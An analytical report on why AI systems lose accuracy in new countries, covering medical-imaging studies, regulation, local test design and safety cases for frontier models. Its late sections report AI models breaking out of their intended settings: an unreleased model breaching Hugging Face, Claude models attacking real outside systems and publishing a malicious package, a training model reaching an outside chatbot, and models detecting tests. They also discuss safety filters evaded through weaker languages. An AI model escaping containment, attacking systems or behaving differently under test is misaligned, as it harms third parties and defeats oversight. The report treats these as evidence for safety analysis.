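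In a second experiment, the researchers gradually added women from the phone collection to the training data and tested each version on 230 others. The model misclassified 65.7% of cases with 65 women added and 27.8% with 350. The AUCs levelled off at about 0.9, well above the results for Bolivia. This hints that it helps to train on photographs from the same clinics, not just the same phone, although a model that had only learned to recognise the Brazilian clinic would also have scored well.

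When a test changes several things at once, it is harder to tell which one caused the loss. Tran, Sümer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Global AI-Driven Cervical Cancer Screening*, trained a similar model on German and Indian photographs. Its AUC was 0.74 in Germany, 0.80 at a different Indian hospital, 0.60 in Cambodia and 0.54 in Romania. The model did better in the two countries represented in its training data, but the cameras, the patients and the share of women with serious lesions also differed. The Romanian test used only 100 photographs, so the true AUC there could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.65.

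Even a large test in ordinary clinics may reveal little about what caused a loss of accuracy. *Performance of an artificial intelligence-based tool for cervical precancer screening* (Phiri and Parham) evaluates an AI tool at government health facilities in five African countries. Among 18,086 women with a confirmed result, the tool had 60.1% sensitivity and 81.9% specificity for serious lesions, compared with 90.4% and 80.1% for an HPV test. A health ministry could use those figures to choose between the tests, but they do not measure how much accuracy the AI tool lost in moving to new countries.

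### When the AUC rises and specificity collapses

The choice of measure can hide a loss altogether. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish. They set the thresholds on the training collection and kept them fixed when testing on the others. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet101, trained on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California, averaged over five conditions and the label "no finding".

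| | Stanford | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Sensitivity | 75.3% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 56.4% | 10.0% |

The network's AUC was higher in Spain than at Stanford. But at the old thresholds, it wrongly flagged 90% of negative cases in Spain, compared with 44% at Stanford. The Spanish X-rays generally received higher scores, so new thresholds could correct much of the loss, as with the tuberculosis software.

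New thresholds would not have fixed every network. With the same training data, the AUC in Spain ranged from 0.543 to 0.880 across networks, so the loss came from the combination of network and hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per collection, so chance variation in training may account for some of the spread.

The labels are another possible cause. Software had extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports, and when two radiologists checked a sample from two of the American collections, they often disagreed with the labels. The researchers also trained a model to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was right almost every time. The images evidently carry traces of each collection's equipment and processing, which a diagnostic model could wrongly treat as signs of disease.

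### Whether explanation maps can reveal errors

Some products display a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A doctor might hope to use it to notice when the software has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used both networks at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

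The thresholds failed again, often in the opposite direction. One network caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for that condition there was still 0.83. Average AUCs were higher in Hanoi than at the NIH, probably in part because five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label.

The maps were a poor guide to errors. For a set of Stanford findings, the brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists asked to mark the same findings. The researchers also added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the chest to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The detector's AUC improved by no more than 0.011 at any hospital.

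For one network, using the maps made the detector perform worse in Hanoi. The detector had learned from NIH data, where flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, to rate such flags as less reliable, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal came from differences in which conditions the network flagged at each hospital and how often those flags were wrong.

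The network's confidence was a better signal of whether a flag was correct than how concentrated its map was. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's flags were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% among the more confident half of flags and 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated maps.

The study did not test whether radiologists looking at the maps would notice errors that this measure missed, and other ways of summarising a map might work better. Retraining the detector on local cases helped it find some missed conditions but did not help it find wrong flags. Chapagai and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to use their labelled local cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

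## What evidence a decision to deploy should require

Testing a system on local cases with known answers is the surest way to find out whether it works in a new place, but many buyers have no such cases when they choose a product. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough, who should collect it and whether clinics or lenders should be allowed to use the system in the meantime. Laws on these questions also differ between countries.

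### Where the evidence should come from

Many researchers want a system to pass an outside test before a regulator approves it. One careful test can protect every later patient, including those at clinics that could never run their own. It also lets buyers compare products on the same cases. Its main weakness is that the result holds only for the places tested. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the places where the system will be used.

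Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, an American maker of hospital record software. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 at three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit the next version to each hospital's patients. That version is apparently the sepsis alert discussed at the start. It ranked patients much better, although local tuning was probably not the only improvement.

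Youssef and colleagues would replace outside validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test at intervals. Their best argument concerns models whose inputs depend on how a hospital delivers care. They would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In a shorter article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), they add that staff at different sites may respond differently to the same output, which a test elsewhere cannot reveal.

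The main difficulty is that small sites produce unreliable results. A clinic with 20 ill patients can measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about 13 percentage points. If a hundred such clinics each ran a test, some would reject a good system and others would keep a bad one. The Vietnamese hospitals in the covid study had also never recorded several of the measurements the British model needed, although Youssef and colleagues expect access to past records to become normal in healthcare.

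A regulator can instead rely on a decision made abroad. This makes sense for a small agency that cannot review more than a thousand AI devices alone, and it brings products to patients sooner. However, the foreign regulator considered its own population. Google's European mark covered Thailand before fieldwork had shown how the software would perform in clinics there. The foreign files may also lack information the second country needs. Xtalks, a trade publication, cites a review in which only 3.6% of AI device approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity.

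Training a model on data from many countries is not enough reason to skip testing it in the next one, although nobody can test a model everywhere. Varied data does help. Adding phone photographs from five other countries made the cervical screening model much better at finding precancer in Bolivia. But the anaemia models, each trained on data from 15 countries, lost almost no performance in some places and did no better than guessing in others. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) allows for skipping an outside test if the development data already represent the target population well enough, but checking whether they do still takes data from that population.

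### What European law will require

Under *Article 10*, paragraph 4, of the EU's AI Act, the data used to develop and test a high-risk system must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, but only as far as the system's purpose requires. The Act uses the term "validation" data mainly for data used to tune a system.

The European Commission's *Article 42* requires regulators to presume that a system meets the requirement in Article 10(4) if its developers have trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use. The presumption does not cover the Act's separate accuracy requirements.

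Neither article sets a minimum number of local cases or a minimum performance, and neither specifies whether a "geographical" setting is a continent, a country or a hospital. A company that had trained and tested a model on Dutch children could therefore argue that its data were European, but the Dutch kidney model ranked patients much less accurately in Germany and France.

Technical standards could supply some of this detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the delay as one reason for the changes. Most duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Linklaters lists creditworthiness tools in the first group, whose duties were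 originally due to start in August 2026, and medical devices in the second, whose duties were due to start in August 2027.

Device makers had lobbied to have the AI requirements applied only through medical-device law. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that the final agreement rejected this. The amendment lets the Commission limit duplicate requirements where device law already gives equal protection. It also lets developers, with safeguards, test high-risk medical AI under real conditions before selling it, which could make local evidence easier to collect. These rules don't help a clinic in Kenya if the company sells the system only outside Europe.

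### Foreign data in American, Indian and South African rules

American law allows a company to rely entirely on foreign clinical data even for premarket approval, the most demanding route for a medical device. FindLaw's *Research conducted outside the United States* reproduces the conditions: the data must apply to the American population and American medical practice, the investigators must be competent, and the FDA must be able to verify the data if it thinks an inspection is necessary. A separate statute requires the FDA to accept foreign device data for review and to give its reasons if it finds them inadequate, according to the National Law Review.

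*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) notes that companies usually need to show only that an AI product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not require following new patients over time.

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA warned that foreign training data can bias a model if patients, medical practice or standards of care differ from those in the United States. It recommended that validation data sufficiently represent the intended patients and that developers report results by site and equipment. It also asked developers to state whether the test data came from sites that played no part in development. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that developers should validate AI in the population that will use it.

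The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The guidance's recommendations are not binding. They are designed to protect American patients, so they do not require American companies to show that their products work in the countries they export to.

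India's device regulator, CDSCO, issued its own guidance in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that companies with models trained or validated abroad may have to justify using them in Indian clinics and also validate them in representative Indian patients. Usability tests have to reflect Indian clinical workflows, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference*. Such tests could catch problems like those nurses had in Thailand. Conventus Law adds that an already licensed device counts as investigational if a company proposes it for a new patient population.

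The word "may" leaves the regulator a lot of discretion over when to demand Indian data. BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO releases guidance document on medical device software* reports that the guidance describes current practice and does not create a new control.

South Africa has relied more heavily on decisions made elsewhere. Its regulator, SAHPRA, has asked importers of higher-risk devices to prove that the product is already authorised in Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States. This keeps SAHPRA's workload manageable, but regulators in those places have no duty to check performance on South African patients. A South African clinic could not have learned from authorisation abroad that a threshold chosen in Vietnam could miss a third of its tuberculosis cases.

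### Bridging studies for drugs

Drug regulators have faced the same question for longer. Their international guideline on foreign trial data, ICH E5, dates from 1998. According to *Using Foreign Clinical Data*, the guideline divides the relevant differences between populations into intrinsic factors, such as genes, and extrinsic ones, such as diet and medical practice. If these factors might change a drug's effect, the regulator can ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new region that tests whether the foreign results carry over.

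Suppose a large foreign trial has shown that a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes. A company might test several doses on 150 local patients and measure their blood pressure for a few weeks. If these patients respond to each dose much as the foreign patients did, the regulator can accept the foreign evidence on strokes, which would take years to collect again.

A later guideline, ICH E17, covers trials that recruit in several regions at once under a single plan. Researchers decide in advance how many patients each region should contribute, so they can check whether the results are consistent across regions. RAPS reports that Japan's regulator sometimes lets companies cite an overseas trial if they have domestic data to compare it with.

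The equivalent for AI would be a local test on a few hundred cases, which a regulator could use to decide whether to trust larger foreign studies of the same system. This would provide some local evidence without repeating all the foreign work. But unlike a tablet, which has the same contents in every hospital, an AI system receives input that depends on local cameras, forms and staff. These can differ between two hospitals in one city, so the results of a regional study may not apply to every site in the region.

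Pharmacologists can also predict to some extent which drugs will cause problems in a new population. A drug with a narrow gap between the effective and the harmful dose is more likely to need a bridging study. No comparable way to predict problems exists for AI models, and Youssef and colleagues note that researchers have no validated measure of how similar two populations are. Software also changes after approval, and in the tuberculosis programmes an update changed the scores.

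AI is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because researchers can run the software on stored X-rays from a new country without exposing anyone to risk. They can also retrain it if the result is poor, which they can't do with a drug.

### How many people a local test needs

The number of true cases needed to estimate sensitivity is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 138.

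Those are people who have the disease. If researchers have to find them by screening the population, the total depends on prevalence.

| Margin of error | True cases needed | People to screen at 10% prevalence | People to screen at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 3 points | 384 | 3,840 | 38,400 |

Everyone screened needs the reference test, such as a sputum culture, because otherwise the cases the software misses go undetected. The laboratory in Manila could handle 30 referrals a day, so testing 13,800 people would take 460 working days.

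Specificity is much easier to measure. Estimating a specificity of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 people without the disease, and any screening programme has plenty of those. Results for separate groups are harder to get, though. Estimating sensitivity equally precisely for people with HIV takes another 138 cases among them.

Even a test with 138 cases cannot show whether a system's sensitivity meets a target of exactly 90%. A system whose true sensitivity is 90% would score below that in roughly half of such tests. Before testing, the programme should therefore set the lowest sensitivity it could tolerate, and afterwards check whether the whole margin of error lies above it.

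### Cheaper designs

An enriched sample contains a higher proportion of ill people than the population does. A hospital could take 138 confirmed cases from its records and add 323 people known to be healthy, so the study would need 461 people instead of 13,800. However, cases that doctors have already found are often more advanced, so the software may look better than it would in screening. Evaluators also have to recalculate the positive predictive value for the population's prevalence. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it would be 56% in this sample but about 3% at a prevalence of 1%.

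Another way to save money is to test everyone the software flags but only a random tenth of the rest. This design measures false alarms well, but it can badly misjudge how many cases the software misses. In a screening of 13,800 people, the same software would flag about 4,220, including 124 of the 138 ill people. Testing a tenth of the others would bring the total to about 5,180 tests, but that sample would include only one or two of the 14 missed cases on average. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the sample included none of them, 93% if it included one, and 81% if it included three.

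In silent running, the software processes real patients' data but staff do not see the output, which researchers later compare with the diagnosis. Youssef and colleagues recommend this where a hospital has no past records, and say that even a small amount of data from a short period can help engineers adapt the model. Silent running tests the software with local equipment and the pictures that staff take on an ordinary day, but it cannot show what staff would do with a warning. If the comparison relies on existing diagnoses, a patient whose disease both the doctor and the software missed counts as healthy. Silent running can also be slow, since a clinic that screens 50 people a day at 1% prevalence would need 276 working days to see 138 cases.

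A staged release starts with a few sites and expands only if the results are acceptable. It is the only one of these designs that shows how far patients travel, whether staff ignore alerts and whether a referral leads to treatment. If a ministry randomly chooses which clinics start first, it can compare them with those still waiting. In practice, the first clinics are often volunteers with better staff and internet connections. Rare harms can also go unnoticed. If the first 300 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1%. Penda's early check of 100 cases could likewise have missed harmful advice that occurred in as many as 3% of cases.

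A buyer with no local patients to study can alter existing images to imitate local equipment. Soliman did this with an open model that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, using 21 scans with 126 nodules. The model found 45.2% of the nodules on the original scans, but only 26.2% when Soliman imitated a scanner set to produce 5 mm slices. Imitating lower radiation doses reduced detection by only three or four percentage points. A hospital that uses thick slices would have reason to be wary of this model, although 21 scans are too few to measure the loss precisely and the method does not test the model on local patients.

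### A ladder of evidence

The amount of evidence required can depend on how much harm an error could cause. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's framework as considering how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause, and supports this approach.

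The ladder below combines the positions and cases above, and no regulator has adopted it. It adds the question of whether anyone would notice an error in time to reverse it. Each rung also requires the evidence from the rungs below it.

| Rung | Effect of an error | Example | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor, and the user would notice | Subtitles for a lecture | An outside test in a similar setting and a short trial with local users | A way to report errors |
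| 2 | Moderate, and someone can correct it soon | Crop advice that an extension officer checks | A local test on stored or enriched cases | Regular checks of randomly chosen outputs |
| 3 | Serious, or unlikely to be noticed | Eye screening, automatic loan decisions | Silent running or a randomised pilot, then a staged release | Checks on people the system cleared or refused, and a new test after each update |
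| 4 | Severe and irreversible, with nobody checking | Software that changes a patient's treatment by itself | A controlled trial that measures outcomes in a comparable setting | Continuous monitoring by someone who can stop the system |

Foreign approval and broad training data are good reasons to try a system, but from the second rung up they do not replace a local test. A human check can move a system down a rung only if it catches the system's errors. At Penda's clinics, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the clinical officers' final notes.

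Suppose a health ministry is considering eye-screening software that has performed well in Thailand and India. Patients whose disease is missed can lose their sight, and may notice nothing until it is too late, so the software belongs on the third rung. The figures from the Thai accuracy study imply that about 16% of the patients had sight-threatening disease. If the share is similar in the new country, the ministry would need only about 860 patients to find 138 cases. It could run the software silently on all of them while specialists grade every photograph, including those the software rejects.

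Problems with photographs would show up much sooner than missed cases. Three hundred photographs from ordinary clinics are enough to measure a rejection rate of 21%, roughly that of the Thai clinics, to within 5 points. Running the system silently for a few weeks could have revealed the problem before any patient made an unnecessary trip. The ministry would then need a staged release to find out how many referred patients reach a specialist. After that, it could check a random sample every three months, as the partners in Tamil Nadu did.

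A lender that wants to use a foreign phone-based model has a harder problem because it has no local repayment records. The loans may be only $15 each, but applicants whom the model wrongly refuses never get the chance to show that they would have repaid, so automatic refusals belong on the third rung too. The lender could make small loans to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, whatever their scores, and see who repays. If a fifth defaulted, as in CGAP's Tanzanian data, the 200 defaulters would be enough to measure an AUC of 0.65 to within about 0.05. The African scorecard's test in Peru, with 35 defaulters, had a margin of 0.10.

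The lender would lose at most $3,000 in principal. The borrowers also bear a risk, so the lender should not charge penalties or report defaulters to a credit bureau during the pilot. This leniency might encourage default, and the results might not hold for larger loans. Once the model is in use, the lender would have to keep approving a small random share of the applicants the model rejects. In the EU, lenders using such a model will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights once the postponed duties apply.

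### Places with few specialists

Gathering evidence takes time, and people who have no doctor may be harmed while they wait. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. This objection is valid, but how much it matters depends on what care people already get.

Suppose 100 people in a district fall ill each year and existing care finds 50 of them. The software should find 90, but it may have lost so much accuracy in the move that it finds only 40. If it would find 90, delaying its use for a six-month test means missing 20 cases. If it would find only 40 and the district skips the test, the district misses 10 more cases a year than it would with existing care, or 50 if nobody notices for five years. On these figures, testing first finds more cases on average if the chance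 that the software finds only 40 exceeds about 29%.

If existing care finds only 10 of the 100, even the weakened software would find 30 more people a year, so waiting can only increase the number of missed cases. In that case, the district should start a staged release at once and test the software while using it, unless false alarms would overwhelm the few specialists available. The district has to compare the software with the care people actually receive, which may be much worse than a specialist's.

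But a shortage of specialists also means nobody is there to catch mistakes. Datta, in *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, describes chest X-ray software that a Delhi hospital sent to a rural health centre with an older X-ray machine and no radiologist. The software made errors that nobody on site could recognise, and the project closed after a research team finally checked the reports. Datta, a radiologist, names neither the hospital nor the product and gives no figure for the software's accuracy at the health centre, so the story is an illustration rather than strong evidence. It does show why immediate use has to come with regular checks.

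Clinics without a specialist can still run these checks by sending digital images to a doctor elsewhere. This is much easier than sending tissue, as staff in Iraq did when they sent prostate samples to Sweden for scanning. Neighbouring districts with the same equipment can also pool their cases. Five districts with 30 cases each could together estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, although a good average could hide one district where the software fails.

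## What this means for safety cases for general-purpose models

The tests in the previous section suit a system that does one job, such as grading photographs of the eye. General-purpose language models do thousands of jobs, and their developers have begun to use safety cases to justify training and releasing them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. If the context changes and nobody revises the argument, it can fail in the same ways as the systems described so far.

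### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is structured like a tree, with a main claim at the top, such as that a lift is safe for ten passengers. The argument breaks this into smaller claims: the cable can hold ten people, the brake works if the cable snaps, and the doors stay shut between floors. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a load test. A critic can attack the evidence, if the engineers tested a different cable, or the argument, if nobody considered a fire. Installing the same lift by the sea can also undermine the case, because a load test that was accurate for a cable in dry air may not apply to one exposed to salt air.

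Developers of self-driving cars deal with this by writing limits into the top claim. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. A company might claim only that its cars are safe on the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h and without snow. The company then knows what its evidence has to cover, and needs more before it enters a second city. The domain doesn't have to follow national borders, since two cities in one country can have very different winters.

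Such a limit protects people only if the car can detect that it has left the domain and then do something safe, such as pull over. Google's eye-screening software in Thailand met only the first condition. Its quality rule detected photographs outside the range it could grade, but the clinics had no good plan for those patients.

A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. Anyone with an internet connection can ask it about almost anything in almost any language. If a farmer in Kano asks about planting dates, the model answers whether or not anyone has tested it on Nigerian farming. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real tasks, so a developer could name those users and tasks in its safety claim. But the developer of a public chatbot knows little about either. Companies that build a product on someone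 else's model, as Penda Health did for its clinics, know more, but the paper excludes them from its definition of a developer.

### Which evidence travels

A developer can argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that people would catch the error. The table ranks these claims by how well their evidence carries over to another country. The ranking is an inference from the country cases, and no developer has published it.

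| Claim | Example | What stays the same abroad | What can undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the model can do | It cannot guide a beginner through making a nerve agent | The model itself | An update, better tools, more skilled users |
| Safeguards that work | A filter blocks requests for help with weapons | The filter and its threshold | Another language, or a copy of the model without the filter |
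| People or institutions that catch errors | A clinician rejects harmful advice | Very little | Training, workload, distance to a specialist |

A claim that a model can do something useful needs local evidence far more than a claim that it can't do something dangerous. A company usually ships the same model everywhere, so if skilled testers with plenty of time can't get it to do something in London, ordinary users in Lagos probably can't either. However, this reasoning applies only to harms that require ability. In most of the country cases, the problem was that a system did its job badly. One speech recogniser could barely transcribe Malayalam, for example, and ChatGPT gave farmers in Kano the wrong planting dates.

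Safeguards are less portable. A filter is usually a predictive system that scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so it can fail the way the tuberculosis software did. That software missed far more cases in South Africa when it used a threshold chosen in Vietnam. A filter tuned on English requests could rank Hausa requests correctly by risk and still miss many more of the dangerous ones. The joint tests by government institutes found that the strength of safeguards varies with language.

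For deliberate misuse, the language of a request matters more than the user's country, because an attacker anywhere can translate the request. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 80% in a tenth. The average is about 97%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth language can use it, and the filter will block only 80% of those requests. The developer should therefore report the block rate for the weakest language as well as the average.

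A safeguard also works only if it is running. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. This monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, and a hospital group that runs its own copy of an open model might decide not to pay for something similar.

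In a safety case, claims about people are the least likely to hold in another country. Neither Penda's clinical officers nor the health workers in Kano reliably filtered out a model's bad advice, and staff elsewhere could do better or worse. Institutions can also miss a model's errors. An error that appears only in South Africa could get past both the South African regulator and the foreign regulators whose decisions it has relied on.

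### A safety case for a clinical assistant

Suppose a company has tested an assistant in primary care clinics in country A and wants to sell it in country B. A clinician writes up a visit, the assistant comments on the notes, and the clinician decides what to do. Missed errors could be serious, which puts the assistant on the third rung of the ladder of evidence. Suppose also that its results in country A match those of the first large audit at Penda, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 visits.

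The company's top claim is that, in country B's primary care clinics, the assistant removes more risks from treatment plans than it adds.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from country A | What country B needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom gives harmful advice | It did so in 115 visits (7.8%) | A check by local physicians, using stored notes |
| Clinicians reject harmful advice and use good advice | 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes; clinicians removed a risk of their own in 118 visits | **New evidence from clinicians in country B** |
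| Patients can get the recommended treatment | The clinics stocked the medicines | A check of local medicines, prices and guidelines |
| The company can withdraw the assistant quickly | Staff tested the off switch | A repeat of the same test |

In country A, the assistant added a risk in 4.6% of visits and helped remove a risk in 8.0%. Suppose that in country B it gives harmful advice in 10% of visits, and that busier or less experienced clinicians accept 80% of that advice. It would then add a risk in 8.0% of visits, which would cancel the whole benefit. This assumes that clinicians remove as many of their own risks as before and that all risks are equally serious. The assistant might still score equally well on medical exam questions in both countries.

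Stored notes can't show how clinicians in country B would respond to the advice. The company could borrow the design of the Kano study, in which a physician re-examined each patient and the model's advice never affected treatment. To estimate the share of harmful advice that clinicians accept, to within 10 percentage points, the company would need about 94 pieces of harmful advice. Collecting that many would take roughly 1,200 visits if the model gave harmful advice as often as it did in country A. A physician who saw 25 of these patients a day would need 48 working days.

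Planting errors in written cases would be quicker, but clinicians who know they are in a test may read the advice more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

### OpenAI's stages of release

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls its safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It wants structured safety documents to be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

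OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the period from training to public release. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model.

| Stage | Setting | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
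|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet and company systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations in general | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI therefore accepts that evidence from one setting may not be enough for the next. Before staff use a new model for real work, the company replays records of earlier sessions with its coding tool to see how the model tends to behave. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI expects a sharp rise in the number and variety of users, tasks and environments at public release, so the company runs more evaluations and has outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes the company's research settings from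 those of its customers.

But these stages are based on the model's release, not on where people use it. A hospital in Boston and a clinic in Kano would enter at the same stage, although the review that opened it might have relied on evidence much closer to the Boston hospital's work. These documents are also not mainly meant to address ordinary errors. A governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026 covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, neither of which would normally include a wrong dose for one patient.

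### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a more explicit argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out eight main claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Several of them extend evidence beyond the settings that produced it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models is one reason for thinking that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely in the newer ones.
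- Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- Use by outsiders is less likely to lead to a catastrophe than use inside the company.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

The claim about contexts is the most relevant to an untested country, since a language or an unusual workplace could be the context that triggers misaligned behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may detect tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave in any country. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent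 cybersecurity incidents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

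METR's agreement thus rests on a limit to what the models can do. That kind of evidence should hold about equally well in Kenya and the United States, but it weakens each time a more capable model appears. Developers can also be slow to notice that a limit no longer holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the report, with much more access to internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

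A setting can also differ from its description even if nobody has moved the system. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. A clinic can similarly differ from its safety case, for example if the case assumes that a physician reviews every plan but the physician has left.

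### Do catastrophic risks depend on the country?

A developer could object that country cases have little bearing on the risks its safety case is meant to address. Instructions for making a pathogen can be used in any laboratory with the right equipment, and a model that escapes onto the internet is not confined to one country. None of the documents above states this objection explicitly, but their scope suggests it, as does Anthropic's view that use inside the company poses the greater danger of catastrophe.

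The objection is largely right about limits on a model's ability. It is weaker for filters, because attackers anywhere can exploit a gap in one language. It is also weaker for institutions, because a country with few security engineers or disease laboratories may take longer to notice and contain an attack. This last point is an inference, since the country cases contain no direct evidence about catastrophes.

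If developers accept the objection, they must also accept that a safety case about catastrophes gives a hospital or farm service almost no assurance about everyday errors. A health ministry that reads "low risk" in such a document could easily assume the developer's claim covers those errors too.

### If nobody can test every country

The practical objection is stronger, because testing one task with 138 true cases in each of 190 countries would take more than 26,000 true cases, and a general-purpose model performs thousands of tasks. Anthropic says more broadly that nobody yet knows how to build alignment tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use. Applying this to countries is an inference, but the difficulty is the same.

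Developers could instead test by condition. For a clinical assistant, the conditions might be the language, the style of the notes, staff training, available medicines, national guidelines and the internet connection. If each condition has one standard setting and two harder alternatives, changing one condition at a time takes 13 tests, or about 1,800 cases. The results would apply to any country whose clinics fit the tested conditions. The cervical screening study gives this idea some support, because the camera seemed to matter more than the country.

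This approach can miss interactions between conditions, and testing all 729 combinations would take more tests than there are countries. The list may also omit the condition that matters. For example, an engineer who had never heard of the missed call would not have thought to test the phone-based wealth models for it.

Another reply is to limit the claim. Feakins and colleagues already tie a safety case to a given context, and judging by the country cases, the developer should specify that context, including the languages and types of user it has tested. A company that sells a clinical assistant can enforce the limit by choosing which clinics get access. It could combine the model developer's evidence about the model's abilities and filters with its own evidence about staff and patients. The developer of a public chatbot can publish the same limit but has little power to enforce it, because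 people in untested places can open an account and ask for medical advice.

For that reason, the developer or the local operator also has to monitor the system in use and decide in advance when to withdraw it. An incident during training at OpenAI shows why that decision should be made early. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person began to check three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The sources do not describe a withdrawal rule for a single country, so the following rule is an inference.

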